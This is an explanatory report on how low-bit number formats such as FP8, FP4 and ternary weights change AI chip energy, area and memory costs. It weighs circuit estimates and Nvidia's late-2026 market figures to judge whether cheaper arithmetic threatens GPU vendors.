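# How low-precision arithmetic affects the cost of AI hardware and the market position of GPU vendors

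## Number formats, AI chips and the argument about GPU demand

Low-precision arithmetic is calculation with numbers that take up few bits, the binary digits in which computers store data. Most scientific software uses 32 or 64 bits per number. AI models can use far fewer. The standard is 16 or 8 bits, and chip makers and model developers are moving towards 4. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and multiplying them requires smaller circuits and less energy, so a chip of the same size can do more calculations per second.

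Many of these calculations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to render images, and Nvidia is the leading seller of GPUs for AI. Lower-precision number formats have helped Nvidia so far. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) reports Nvidia's estimate that the speed of a single AI chip rose a thousandfold in ten years, with leaner number formats contributing up to 16-fold, more than any other single cause, and finer manufacturing about 2.5-fold. But some analysts expect the next cuts in precision to hurt the company, because customers could buy fewer GPUs or switch to cheaper specialised chips.

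### Why running a model is mostly matrix multiplication

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists, called activations, by grids of weights and passes on the results. A grid of numbers is a matrix, so this operation is called matrix multiplication. Badri and Shaji (2026) write in *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI*, an article on the methods the software company Dropbox uses, that most of the computing happens in the layers that apply weights and in the attention mechanism, which works out which parts of the input matter to which others.

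Language models require a lot of arithmetic. Patel gives the example of an operation in GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, that multiplies a 2,048 × 12,288 matrix by a 12,288 × 49,152 matrix. Each number in the result is the sum of 12,288 products, and the result holds about 100 million numbers, so this single operation takes about 1.2 trillion multiply-add steps. According to IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency*, even a small model with 8 billion parameters needs more than 20 trillion operations to answer a 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token response.

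A chip does this work in thousands of multiply-add units running side by side. For every token the model generates, the weights have to travel to these units from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the expensive fast memory packaged beside an AI chip. So does the key-value cache, a running store of intermediate results for the text so far, which IBM Research says can be up to eight times the size of the model on many production servers. Badri and Shaji find that speed is limited more by arithmetic when a chip reads long prompts or serves many users at once, and more by memory when it handles few simultaneous requests.

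### How chips store numbers

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store and calculate with each number. What those bits mean depends on the format.

Integer formats space their values evenly. INT8 covers the whole numbers from -128 to 127, and INT4 those from -8 to 7. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest for the mantissa, which sets the precision. FP32, the old standard, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and BF16, with 8 and 7, which gives up precision for range. FP8 has two versions, one with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits and the other with 4 and 3. FP4 has only 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, which leaves eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

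FP4's values are concentrated near zero. This suits language models, because most of their weights are also near zero, with a few outliers that have a large effect on the model's behaviour. Integer formats need simpler circuits, but their values are evenly spaced regardless of how the weights are distributed.

Quantization converts a model's numbers to a format with fewer bits. The usual method, described in the tutorial *Quantization for LLM*, is to divide a group of numbers by a scale factor, round each result to the nearest value in the format, and later multiply by the scale factor. The scale factor is the largest magnitude in the group divided by the largest value in the format.

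An INT4 format that uses the integers from -7 to 7 can store the weights 0.90, 0.31, -0.12 and 0.02 with a scale factor of 0.90 / 7, or about 0.129. Dividing by the scale factor and rounding gives 7, 2, -1 and 0, and multiplying back gives 0.90, 0.26, -0.13 and 0. The largest weight is recovered exactly and the others have small errors. If the group also contains an outlier of 9.0, the scale factor is ten times larger and the original four weights become 1, 0, 0 and 0, which loses nearly all of their information.

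Block scaling limits this damage by giving each small group of numbers, typically 16 or 32, its own scale factor, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its block. The MX formats, an open industry standard, use blocks of 32 and scale factors that must be powers of two. MXFP8 and MXFP4 are the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point versions. NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor in FP8, which allows finer steps than powers of two.

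For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.90, the ideal scale factor is 0.15, because FP4's largest value is 6. MXFP4 has to use 0.125 or 0.25, which turns the weight into 0.75 or 1.00. NVFP4 can use 0.156, which gives 0.94. Badri and Shaji report that MXFP4's coarse scale factors noticeably reduce accuracy, though they could recover most of the loss with simple adjustments after training.

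The memory saving is the simplest to calculate. One trillion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB), and halving the bits per weight halves that total. The scale factors offset a little of the saving, since an 8-bit factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit per number.

| Format of the weights | Bits per weight, scale factors included | Size of a one-trillion-parameter model |
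|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 2,000 GB |
| FP8 or INT8 | 8 | 1,000 GB |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 1,031 GB |
| FP4 or INT4, before scale factors | 4 | 500 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 531 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 563 GB |
| Ternary, at the theoretical minimum | 1.58 | 198 GB |

If each chip has 250 GB of HBM, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would fill eight chips at 16 bits, four at 8 bits and two at 4 bits. Kimi-K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, is this size, and its developers store the weights in INT4.

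They do not calculate in INT4, however. Kimi-K2.5 uses a scheme called W4A16, which stores weights in 4 bits and keeps activations in BF16. The chip converts each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so W4A16 saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. Badri and Shaji found that it can even run slower than plain 16-bit calculation when arithmetic is the bottleneck, because of the extra conversion.

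Low precision also saves on arithmetic if the chip has native support, meaning circuits that calculate directly in the low-bit format. IBM Research points out that without it, a low-precision calculation still takes up the area and power of a high-precision multiplier. According to Badri and Shaji, with native support, halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second in the matrix units of current GPUs.

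Ternary weights, the most extreme case, can only be -1, 0 or 1. Three options carry log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, so these models are often called "1.58-bit". Multiplying by a ternary weight only requires adding, subtracting or skipping, so in principle a chip needs no multipliers for this step. Current GPUs cannot exploit this well because their matrix units are built around multiplication. Badri and Shaji mention experiments with custom chips for ternary models, which have not spread widely because of limited software support and doubts about the models' quality.

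### Training and inference

Training produces a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both are mostly matrix multiplication, but training is more sensitive to rounding. Patel counts three matrix multiplications in each training step and one in inference. Training's three are the forward pass through the model and two more, in the backward calculation, that work out how each weight should change. These changes are tiny compared with the weights and would be lost to rounding in a low-precision format, so developers keep a master copy of the weights in higher precision. The numbers in the backward calculation also have more extreme outliers.

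Inference has therefore usually moved to small formats before training. A developer can quantize a finished model, which takes little compute, or use quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding to few bits during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. Patel judged quantization-aware training generally more effective but more compute-intensive.

Two measures describe how economically a system does inference. Cost per token is the hardware and running cost of processing one token, usually given per million tokens. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Serving many users at once on one chip lowers the cost per token but slows replies, so a cost comparison between two chips means little unless both deliver the same interactivity.

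### GPUs and specialised accelerators

A GPU can run almost any program that splits into many parallel parts, from weather models to games. A specialised accelerator is designed only for AI calculations. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) ran neural-network inference 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency. TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips arrange their multiply-add units in a grid, where each unit passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip accesses memory less often. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Groq built chips for fast inference until Nvidia took on its team in a $20 billion deal.

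AI chips differ from GPUs less than the names suggest. Nvidia's GPUs do their matrix multiplication in dedicated circuits, the Tensor Cores, and AMD's have an equivalent. The remaining difference is how much risk each designer will take on specialization. A chip that does only one kind of arithmetic can leave out everything else, but it takes years to design and sell, and the next generation of models may need a format it lacks. Patel describes this as the hard part for every hardware vendor.

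### The market in December 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, roughly double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, up 110% and about 93% of the total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gross margin was 74.8%, so products that sold for $100 cost Nvidia about $25 to make. For the following quarter, the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion. It expected a lower gross margin of 71 to 72%, according to the filings tracker secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China and covers an extra week.

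Until Nvidia files its full quarterly report, the 10-Q, these November figures come only from its earnings release. On 4 December the company announced that it would miss the filing deadline after finding weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Senior managers had failed to report relationships that company policy required them to disclose. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, cites Nvidia's statement that the weaknesses could lead to a material misstatement in its accounts. The company planned to file within a five-day extension, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*.

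Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Other cloud providers, industrial firms and enterprises bought the remaining $47.5 billion, up 195%. Data-centre revenue as a whole rose 110%, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by only around 70%. The hyperscalers include Google and Amazon, which make their own chips. The slower growth is consistent with in-house chips taking some of the orders, but a supply shortage or a burst of building by smaller clouds would produce the same pattern.

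Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. They are an indirect sign of what these customers plan to spend, because Nvidia makes them in expectation of future orders.

Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing is harder to estimate because most companies do not publish their chip volumes. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its estimates on earnings reports and other evidence, and warns that the uncertainty is often significant. It counts in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at 15 million as of January 2026.

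Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. TPU output has since jumped. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than an eighth of the AI computing power installed worldwide at the start of the year.

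TPUs are now attracting outside buyers too. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI plans to buy them, Oracle will rent them out, and Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them. Peake reports that Anthropic also runs its models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and that AMD, which he ranks second to Nvidia, has commitments from OpenAI and Meta for 6 gigawatts of chips each. Even so, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as extending from training into inference, where specialised chips should have their best chance.

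Nvidia's market share will look larger in dollars than in computing power. Its sales include its large margin, while Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. Epoch AI leaves out servers and buildings for both companies' chips.

### The argument in five steps

The case that low-precision arithmetic will weaken GPU vendors strings together five claims, each open to a different kind of test.

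1. Low-bit arithmetic is cheaper per operation. Engineers can check this by estimating the silicon area and energy of a multiply-add unit in each format.

2. Models keep their quality with fewer bits. The best test is a controlled experiment that trains or runs the same model at several precisions and compares the results. The formats that developers choose for their released models are weaker evidence, though they show what people will stake a product on.

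3. The saving reaches the cost of the whole system. Memory, networking, servers and electricity all cost money, and cheaper multiplication leaves much of that bill alone. Measurements of cost per token on chips in use bear on this directly. There is already a hint that arithmetic is only part of the story: Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long, multi-step tasks) grew almost twice as fast as its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6-fold.

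4. Rivals capture the saving, and GPU vendors do not. The evidence here is which chips support which formats natively, what model developers adopt, and who wins the orders. Ternary weights are the most threatening case for GPUs, since a chip without multipliers could leave out the part of the design in which Nvidia has invested most.

5. Demand does not grow enough to offset the lower cost. This is a question for economics, and studies of how buyers respond to cheaper computing address it.

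Share prices and analysts' forecasts reflect what investors believe about this whole chain of claims, along with everything else that moves a stock, so they are not a test of any one claim.

The claim about demand depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by one percent. If the cost per token falls by a factor of k and the elasticity is ε, use grows by a factor of k^ε and total spending changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). If the cost halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people use 1.4 times as many tokens and spend 29% less. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same. At 1.5, use grows by a factor of 2.8 and spending rises by 41%.

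The claims about rivals and about demand can also be judged separately. Nvidia's revenue is total spending on AI chips multiplied by Nvidia's share of it, so a fall in either could hurt the company, and growth in one can hide a loss in the other. If spending rose by 41% while Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60% (illustrative figures), its revenue would still rise by about 6%. Growing sales are therefore weak evidence that Nvidia is holding off its rivals.

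Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) described demand in November as still exceeding supply. But models were also improving and investors were spending heavily during this period, so the growth can't be used to measure how much of the demand came from cheaper computing.

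Others argue that new formats instead help GPU vendors, because each one makes installed chips less competitive. An owner of H100s, which lack the FP4 circuits of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has to compete with cloud providers whose newer chips do the same work with less energy. The sensible response is to buy new GPUs from Nvidia.

Sales figures fit this story. In January 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the B300, a Blackwell chip, already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below a tenth. But a vendor's newest product usually outsells its old one, and the B300 improves on the H100 in more than its number formats. The figures also don't show whether buyers are retiring old chips or adding new ones. When computing power is scarce, an H100 may keep earning money for years after a better chip appears.

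## Circuit estimates of what fewer bits save

The claim that low-bit arithmetic is cheaper per operation is the easiest part of the argument to check, because design software can estimate a circuit's area and power before anyone makes a chip. These estimates support the claim well, but they also set an upper limit, often a low one, on how much a customer can gain from cheaper arithmetic.

### Why multipliers shrink faster than adders

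A circuit multiplies two binary numbers the way people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the rows, so two n-bit numbers need n × n one-bit products. Adding two n-bit numbers takes only about n steps, one per column. Halving the number of bits therefore shrinks an adder to about half its size and a multiplier to about a quarter.

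In floating-point formats, the circuit multiplies only the mantissas and adds the exponents, which takes a small adder. To save a bit, the format leaves out each mantissa's leading 1. The circuit has to put it back before multiplying, so FP8 with 3 mantissa bits needs a 4 × 4 multiplier.

| Format | Multiplier inputs | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 × 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 × 11 | 121 |
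| BF16 | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| INT8 | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (3 mantissa bits) | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| INT4 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 × 2 | 4 |

By this count an FP8 multiplier is a quarter of the size of an INT8 one. Floating point loses that advantage in addition, because the adder needs separate circuitry to align numbers with different exponents, add them, normalize the sum, and round it. To add 1.5 × 2³ (12) and 1.25 × 2⁰ (1.25), the circuit compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number's mantissa three places to the right, and adds to get 1.65625 × 2³. If the mantissa of the sum had come out at 2 or more, or below 1, the normalization step would shift it again and correct the exponent. Rounding to 3 mantissa bits then gives 13 instead of 13.25.

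Integer arithmetic needs no alignment or normalization. Patel cites estimates that an FP8 multiply-add unit takes 40 to 50% more silicon than an INT8 unit and that its energy use is higher by a similar or larger margin. He wrote in January 2024 that this was a large part of why most dedicated inference chips used INT8.

The adder also can't shrink in proportion to the inputs. One result in a large model may be the sum of more than 12,000 products, and most of those products would be lost to rounding if the running total had only 8 bits. Chips therefore keep the total in a wider format, whatever the format of the inputs.

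*Dual-Precision Floating Point Multiply-Accumulate Processing Engine for AI Applications* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit designed for a 28-nanometre process that does either one FP8 multiply-add or two FP4 multiply-adds at a time. The unit has an area of 3,960 square micrometres (µm²). Multiplication takes up 29% of that, while alignment, accumulation and normalization together take up 52%. The rest decodes the inputs and formats the output. The paper's power shares for each stage match the area shares almost exactly, so Kumar and colleagues probably divided up a total instead of estimating each stage's power separately.

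In this design, FP4 delivers twice as many operations per joule as FP8 (3,632 against 1,818 billion operations per second per watt). The gain is smaller than the factor of four expected from the multiplier alone because other circuitry makes up most of the unit.

Measurements on an experimental Nvidia chip show a similar gain. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, presented the chip in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023). Nvidia built it in a 5-nanometre process to run language models in INT8 or in INT4 with block scaling. At its lowest voltage, it performed 39.1 trillion operations per second per watt in INT8 and 95.6 trillion in block-scaled INT4, a gain of 2.4 times. Both figures assume that half the inputs are zero. On BERT-Base, a small language model, the gain was about 2.3 times. The chip has only 141 kilobytes of on-chip memory, so these measurements are little guide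 to the energy needed to move a large model's data from HBM.

### Horowitz's energy figures

Most arguments about how much energy arithmetic uses go back to a table in Mark Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). The table gives energy in picojoules (pJ), trillionths of a joule. Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) reprinted the figures and added circuit areas for a 45-nanometre process.

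| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 16-bit integer addition | 0.05 | 67 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
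| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM (main memory) | 640 | |

The integer rows closely fit the rule above. Addition uses 3.3 times as much energy at 32 bits as at 8 bits, and multiplication uses 15.5 times as much, compared with predicted ratios of 4 and 16. Alignment circuitry helps explain why an FP16 adder takes up 20 times the area of a 16-bit integer adder.

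By these figures, an FP16 multiply-add uses 1.5 pJ. An INT8 multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition uses 0.3 pJ, a fifth as much. But reading a 32-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as 173 FP32 multiplications or 3,200 8-bit ones.

The table's absolute numbers are out of date, because manufacturing has advanced several generations since 45 nanometres and HBM uses less energy than the memory Horowitz described. People still quote the table because the ratios are useful, but a ratio between FP32 and a small integer is a poor guide to a market that has already moved away from FP32.

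### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Nvidia claims that its chips became a thousand times faster in ten years, from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X GPU of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally gets this figure by multiplying gains of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from finer manufacturing and 2 from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero.

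Complex instructions save energy because fetching and decoding any instruction takes about 30 pJ on Dally's figures, 20 times the energy of the single FP16 multiply-add it might trigger. A matrix instruction spreads the same 30 pJ over 110 pJ of useful arithmetic. Specialised accelerators save energy in the same way, so this gives them little advantage over a modern GPU.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updated the figures after Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips with FP4. It put the total gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years. Number formats now accounted for a factor of 32, manufacturing for 3 and larger chips for 2.

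| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2023 | 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chips | not listed | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The first two halvings of precision, from 32 bits to 8, brought a 16-fold gain, or fourfold per halving. The third, from 8 bits to 4, brought only a twofold gain. This matches the circuit estimates, because once the multiplier is small, most of the unit consists of parts that don't shrink with the square of the bit width. Moving to 2-bit or ternary chips should therefore bring a twofold gain or less, rather than the earlier fourfold gain.

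The totals should also be discounted because they are peak rates that include sparsity. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published Patel's article, says that "no one uses" the sparsity feature and that the H100's real FP16 peak is 989 trillion operations per second, half the advertised figure. Without sparsity, the ten-year gain is 500-fold. Energy efficiency also rose less than speed, by a factor of 1,250 over the 12 years, so about a factor of four of the speedup came from chips that draw more power.

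### A cheaper 8-bit format

Researchers are still finding ways to save hardware without reducing the number of bits. *The AetherFloat Family* (Morisaki, 2026) describes a format that changes FP8 in two ways. It stores the leading bit of the mantissa explicitly, which gives up some precision but shrinks the multiplier from 4 × 4 to 3 × 3. Its exponent counts in powers of 4 instead of 2, so the alignment circuit only shifts by even numbers of places. In simulation, the multiply-add unit needed 33% less area and 22% less power than an FP8 unit, and its slowest path was 12% faster.

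The larger exponent steps also widen the range. The top value is 57,344, against 448 for FP8, so outliers no longer overflow and the chip doesn't need block-scaling circuits to find the largest number in each group. Removing those circuits may save little energy, however. In Nvidia's INT4 test chip, support for block scaling added 0.8% to the energy used, according to Dally.

AetherFloat reduces model accuracy. Morisaki converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to the new format without retraining. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.74 to 10.64, compared with 8.80 for block-scaled FP8. Morisaki therefore recommends the format only with quantization-aware training, but has tested that in a single run of 200 steps.

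The hardware figures are also preliminary. They come from design software and an educational 130-nanometre process, whereas current AI chips use 5-nanometre-class processes, and the power estimate assumes a fixed rate of switching activity. Morisaki lists these limits and expects the relative savings to hold on newer processes. That is plausible for the multiplier, but nobody has shown it for a complete chip. Any chip designer would welcome a 22% saving in the multiply-add unit, but Nvidia could adopt the idea as easily as a rival could, subject to Morisaki's pending patent.

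### Replacing multiplication with addition

A more radical proposal got attention in 2024 for an estimate of 95% less energy. Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models*, start from the way a floating-point multiplication expands. If the two mantissas are 1 + a and 1 + b, their product is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

Multiplying two mantissas, (1 + a)(1 + b), gives 1 + a + b + ab, and only ab needs a multiplier. Luo and Sun's algorithm, L-Mul, replaces ab with a constant, which is 1/8 for mantissas of 3 or 4 bits, so the whole operation becomes integer addition. For example, 1.75 × 1.5 is 2.625, and L-Mul gives 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.375, about 10% too low. Other products come out too high, and many of the errors cancel across the thousands of products in each sum. When Luo and Sun used L-Mul in the attention mechanism of existing models,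 the average performance loss on language and reasoning tests was 0.07%.

The idea of replacing multiplication with addition is decades old. *OpenACM* (2026), a tool for designing approximate circuits, traces such multipliers to Mitchell's algorithm, which adds approximate logarithms. Dally also covers logarithmic formats in his slides and warns that they make multiplication easy but addition hard.

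The 95% comes straight from Horowitz's table. An FP32 multiplication costs 3.7 pJ and a 32-bit integer addition 0.1 pJ, a saving of 97%. For 16-bit numbers the saving is about 95%. This covers the multiplication alone. Matrix multiplication also has to add up the products, in floating point, and L-Mul leaves that step as it was:

- In FP32, a multiply-add falls from 4.6 pJ to 1.0 pJ, a saving of 78%, which the paper rounds to 80%.
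- In FP16, it falls from 1.5 pJ to 0.45 pJ, a saving of 70%.

Luo and Sun state that their estimates leave out moving data and controlling the chip. They also chose a baseline that favors L-Mul. In the same table, an ordinary INT8 multiply-add with a 32-bit integer total uses 0.3 pJ, less than the 0.45 pJ of the 16-bit version of L-Mul. Against FP8, they count 157 logic gates for L-Mul and 325 for the usual multiplier, a saving of about half. If the multiplier is 29% of an FP8 multiply-add unit, as in Kumar and colleagues' design, halving it would shrink the unit by about 15%.

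GPUs have no circuits for L-Mul, so Luo and Sun could only simulate it on them, and they recommended specialised hardware. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul*, built it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Their multiplier used 1.34 milliwatts, 42% less than the FPGA maker's exact 8-bit multiplier. They also tested it in two complete accelerators. Compared with INT8 versions, it reduced power by 15% in an image-recognition accelerator, from 9.46 to 8.08 watts, and by 4% in one for graph data, from 8.61 to 8.23 watts. Average accuracy fell by 0.96% in the image models, compared with 0.10% for INT8. Neither accelerator ran a language model, and an FPGA uses power differently from a custom chip, but a saving estimated for one operation should be expected to shrink in a complete system, as it did here from 95% to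 15% and 4%.

Researchers have continued to propose multiplier-free designs. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) builds on weights that are powers of two, which let the chip replace multiplication with shifting the other number left or right. It relies on an earlier simulation for a 5-nanometre process, in which ordinary 4-bit weights cut energy by a factor of 2.5 and power-of-two weights by a factor of 6, compared with an 8-bit by 8-bit multiply-add. These figures, too, cover only the arithmetic unit, as the paper acknowledges.

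Area savings shrink in the same way. *Accuracy-Configurable Floating-Point Multiplier Design for SRAM-Based Compute-in-Memory* (2026) tested an approximate multiplier inside a small block of on-chip memory. The logic shrank by 39%, from 1,829 to 1,116 µm², but the memory took up 16,910 µm² in both versions, so the whole block shrank by less than 4%. Power fell by 42%, so area and power savings can differ.

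### The ceiling on savings from cheaper arithmetic

The total saving is arithmetic's share of the chip's energy multiplied by the cut in arithmetic energy. If arithmetic uses 20% of the energy and a new method cuts arithmetic energy by 95%, the chip saves 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. It then does about 1.23 times as much work per joule, whereas a 95% cut in the whole chip's energy would give 20 times as much. Even eliminating arithmetic energy entirely would save only 20%.

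The share depends heavily on what the chip is doing. Both ends of the range can be calculated for the H100, a 2022 design still in wide use. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per FP16 operation, based on measurements of running GPUs. At the H100's real peak of 989 trillion operations per second, this is 514 watts, or 73% of the chip's 700-watt limit.

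At the other extreme, in *AMMA*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured an H100 while it did attention over long texts for one request at a time. The chip drew 693 watts, almost its limit, while using only 5% of its computing capacity. At 0.52 pJ per operation, the arithmetic accounts for about 26 watts, under 4% of the total. Yu and colleagues attribute 125 watts to static power, which the chip draws even when idle, and less than 200 watts to HBM. The remaining 370 watts or so went to the on-chip network, the cache and the control logic. The cache used 130 watts and hardly ever held the data the chip needed.

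| Share of the H100's matrix capacity in use | Arithmetic power | Share of 700 W | Saving if arithmetic energy falls 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 W | 4% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 129 W | 18% | 17% |
| 50% | 257 W | 37% | 35% |
| 100% | 514 W | 73% | 70% |

The two middle rows assume that the chip draws its full 700 watts throughout, though it may draw less. The last row probably overstates what new arithmetic could save, because a figure measured on a running GPU likely includes the registers and control circuits around the multipliers, which a method like L-Mul would leave in place.

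Newer chips don't obviously raise the share. Yu and colleagues calculate that Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, can do 795 operations for every byte it reads from memory. Attention in their example needs 32, so it would use only 4% of Rubin's peak computing speed. They propose replacing the GPU's computing dies with more memory that has small processors built in, and estimate that this would cut the energy of attention to about a seventh of the H100's. The design hasn't been built, but it suggests that a rival trying to use less energy than GPUs would gain more from changing the memory than from removing multipliers, at least in long conversations served quickly.

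The ceiling assumes that the operator runs the chip the same way as before, but faster arithmetic may allow a better way. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an energy model of Nvidia's older A100 that came within 3 to 7% of measured energy use. The study used the model to simulate matrix units twice as fast, which is roughly the effect of halving the precision on a chip with native support. With the operator's settings unchanged, a simulated cluster of 144 GPUs running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 saved at most 6% of its energy. When the operator could also choose new settings, the saving rose to 31%, because the faster chips could serve more users at once without slowing down replies. This spread the static power and the energy used to read the weights over more tokens.

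So native low precision can help a busy operator more than the direct saving in arithmetic energy suggests. The indirect benefit comes from speed and is available from any chip that runs the format faster, including GPUs. To provide it, L-Mul and ternary weights would have to make chips faster as well as reduce the energy per operation.

### Why fewer bits also save memory traffic

Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. In his talk on energy efficiency, Dally said that the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its number of bits, while the energy needed to multiply it is proportional to the square of that number. Using fewer bits often saves more energy on movement anyway, because movement uses much more energy to begin with. He estimated that adding takes about as much energy per bit as sending the bit 10 micrometres along a wire. A round trip across a large GPU is 48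 millimetres, so moving a number that far takes about as much energy as 4,800 additions.

Reading from HBM takes even more energy. Vartziotis and colleagues use a figure of 11.68 pJ per bit for the H100, so fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ. Multiplying by that weight and adding the result takes about 1 pJ. The chip therefore has to use each fetched weight for roughly 180 tokens before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch.

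Whether it does depends on batching, which means processing several users' requests together so that they share each read of the weights. The table applies these figures to a 70-billion-parameter model, at two operations per weight for each token. It leaves out the key-value cache, static power and scale factors.

| Requests sharing each read | Reading 16-bit weights (joules per token) | Reading 4-bit weights | FP16 arithmetic |
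|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

With one request at a time, 4-bit weights save about 75% of the energy in this table, while arithmetic that used no energy would save less than 1%. With 32 requests, the figures are 64% and 15%. Arithmetic uses more energy than reading the weights only when batches reach the hundreds, where eliminating its energy use would save 59%, against 31% for smaller weights. Processing a long prompt resembles the bottom row, because all its tokens can share each read of the weights. W4A16 doesn't reduce the energy used by arithmetic, but it can still be worthwhile for a service that generates replies in small batches, where reading the weights uses most of the energy.

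Each request has its own key-value cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache traffic per request, and the cache grows with the length of the text. Storing its values in 8 bits instead of 16 halves that traffic at any batch size.

Measurements on real GPUs confirm that data traffic affects power draw. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, ran pairs of matrix multiplications that took about the same time on an Nvidia GPU. In one pair, one multiplication drew 197 watts and the other 236, depending on how often the chip found its data in the cache instead of main memory.

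Storing numbers in fewer bits also frees up memory capacity. When Karfakis and colleagues simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model, doubling each chip's memory saved 28% of the energy, a larger saving than from doubling either its bandwidth or its arithmetic speed. Quantization should give part of that benefit without new memory, but only for the numbers that developers can safely shorten, which is hardest to do in training.

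### What the estimates leave out

Most of these designs exist only in design software, on processes from 130 down to 5 nanometres, and the energy models for complete GPUs omit some of the energy used outside the GPU. Vartziotis and colleagues exclude the server's CPU, the network, power-supply losses and cooling. Karfakis and colleagues include the links between GPUs, at 64 pJ per byte compared with 105 pJ for HBM, but not the switch chips that connect them. Shorter weights don't reduce most of the traffic between GPUs when a model is running, because the GPUs mainly exchange activations, which W4A16 keeps at 16 bits.

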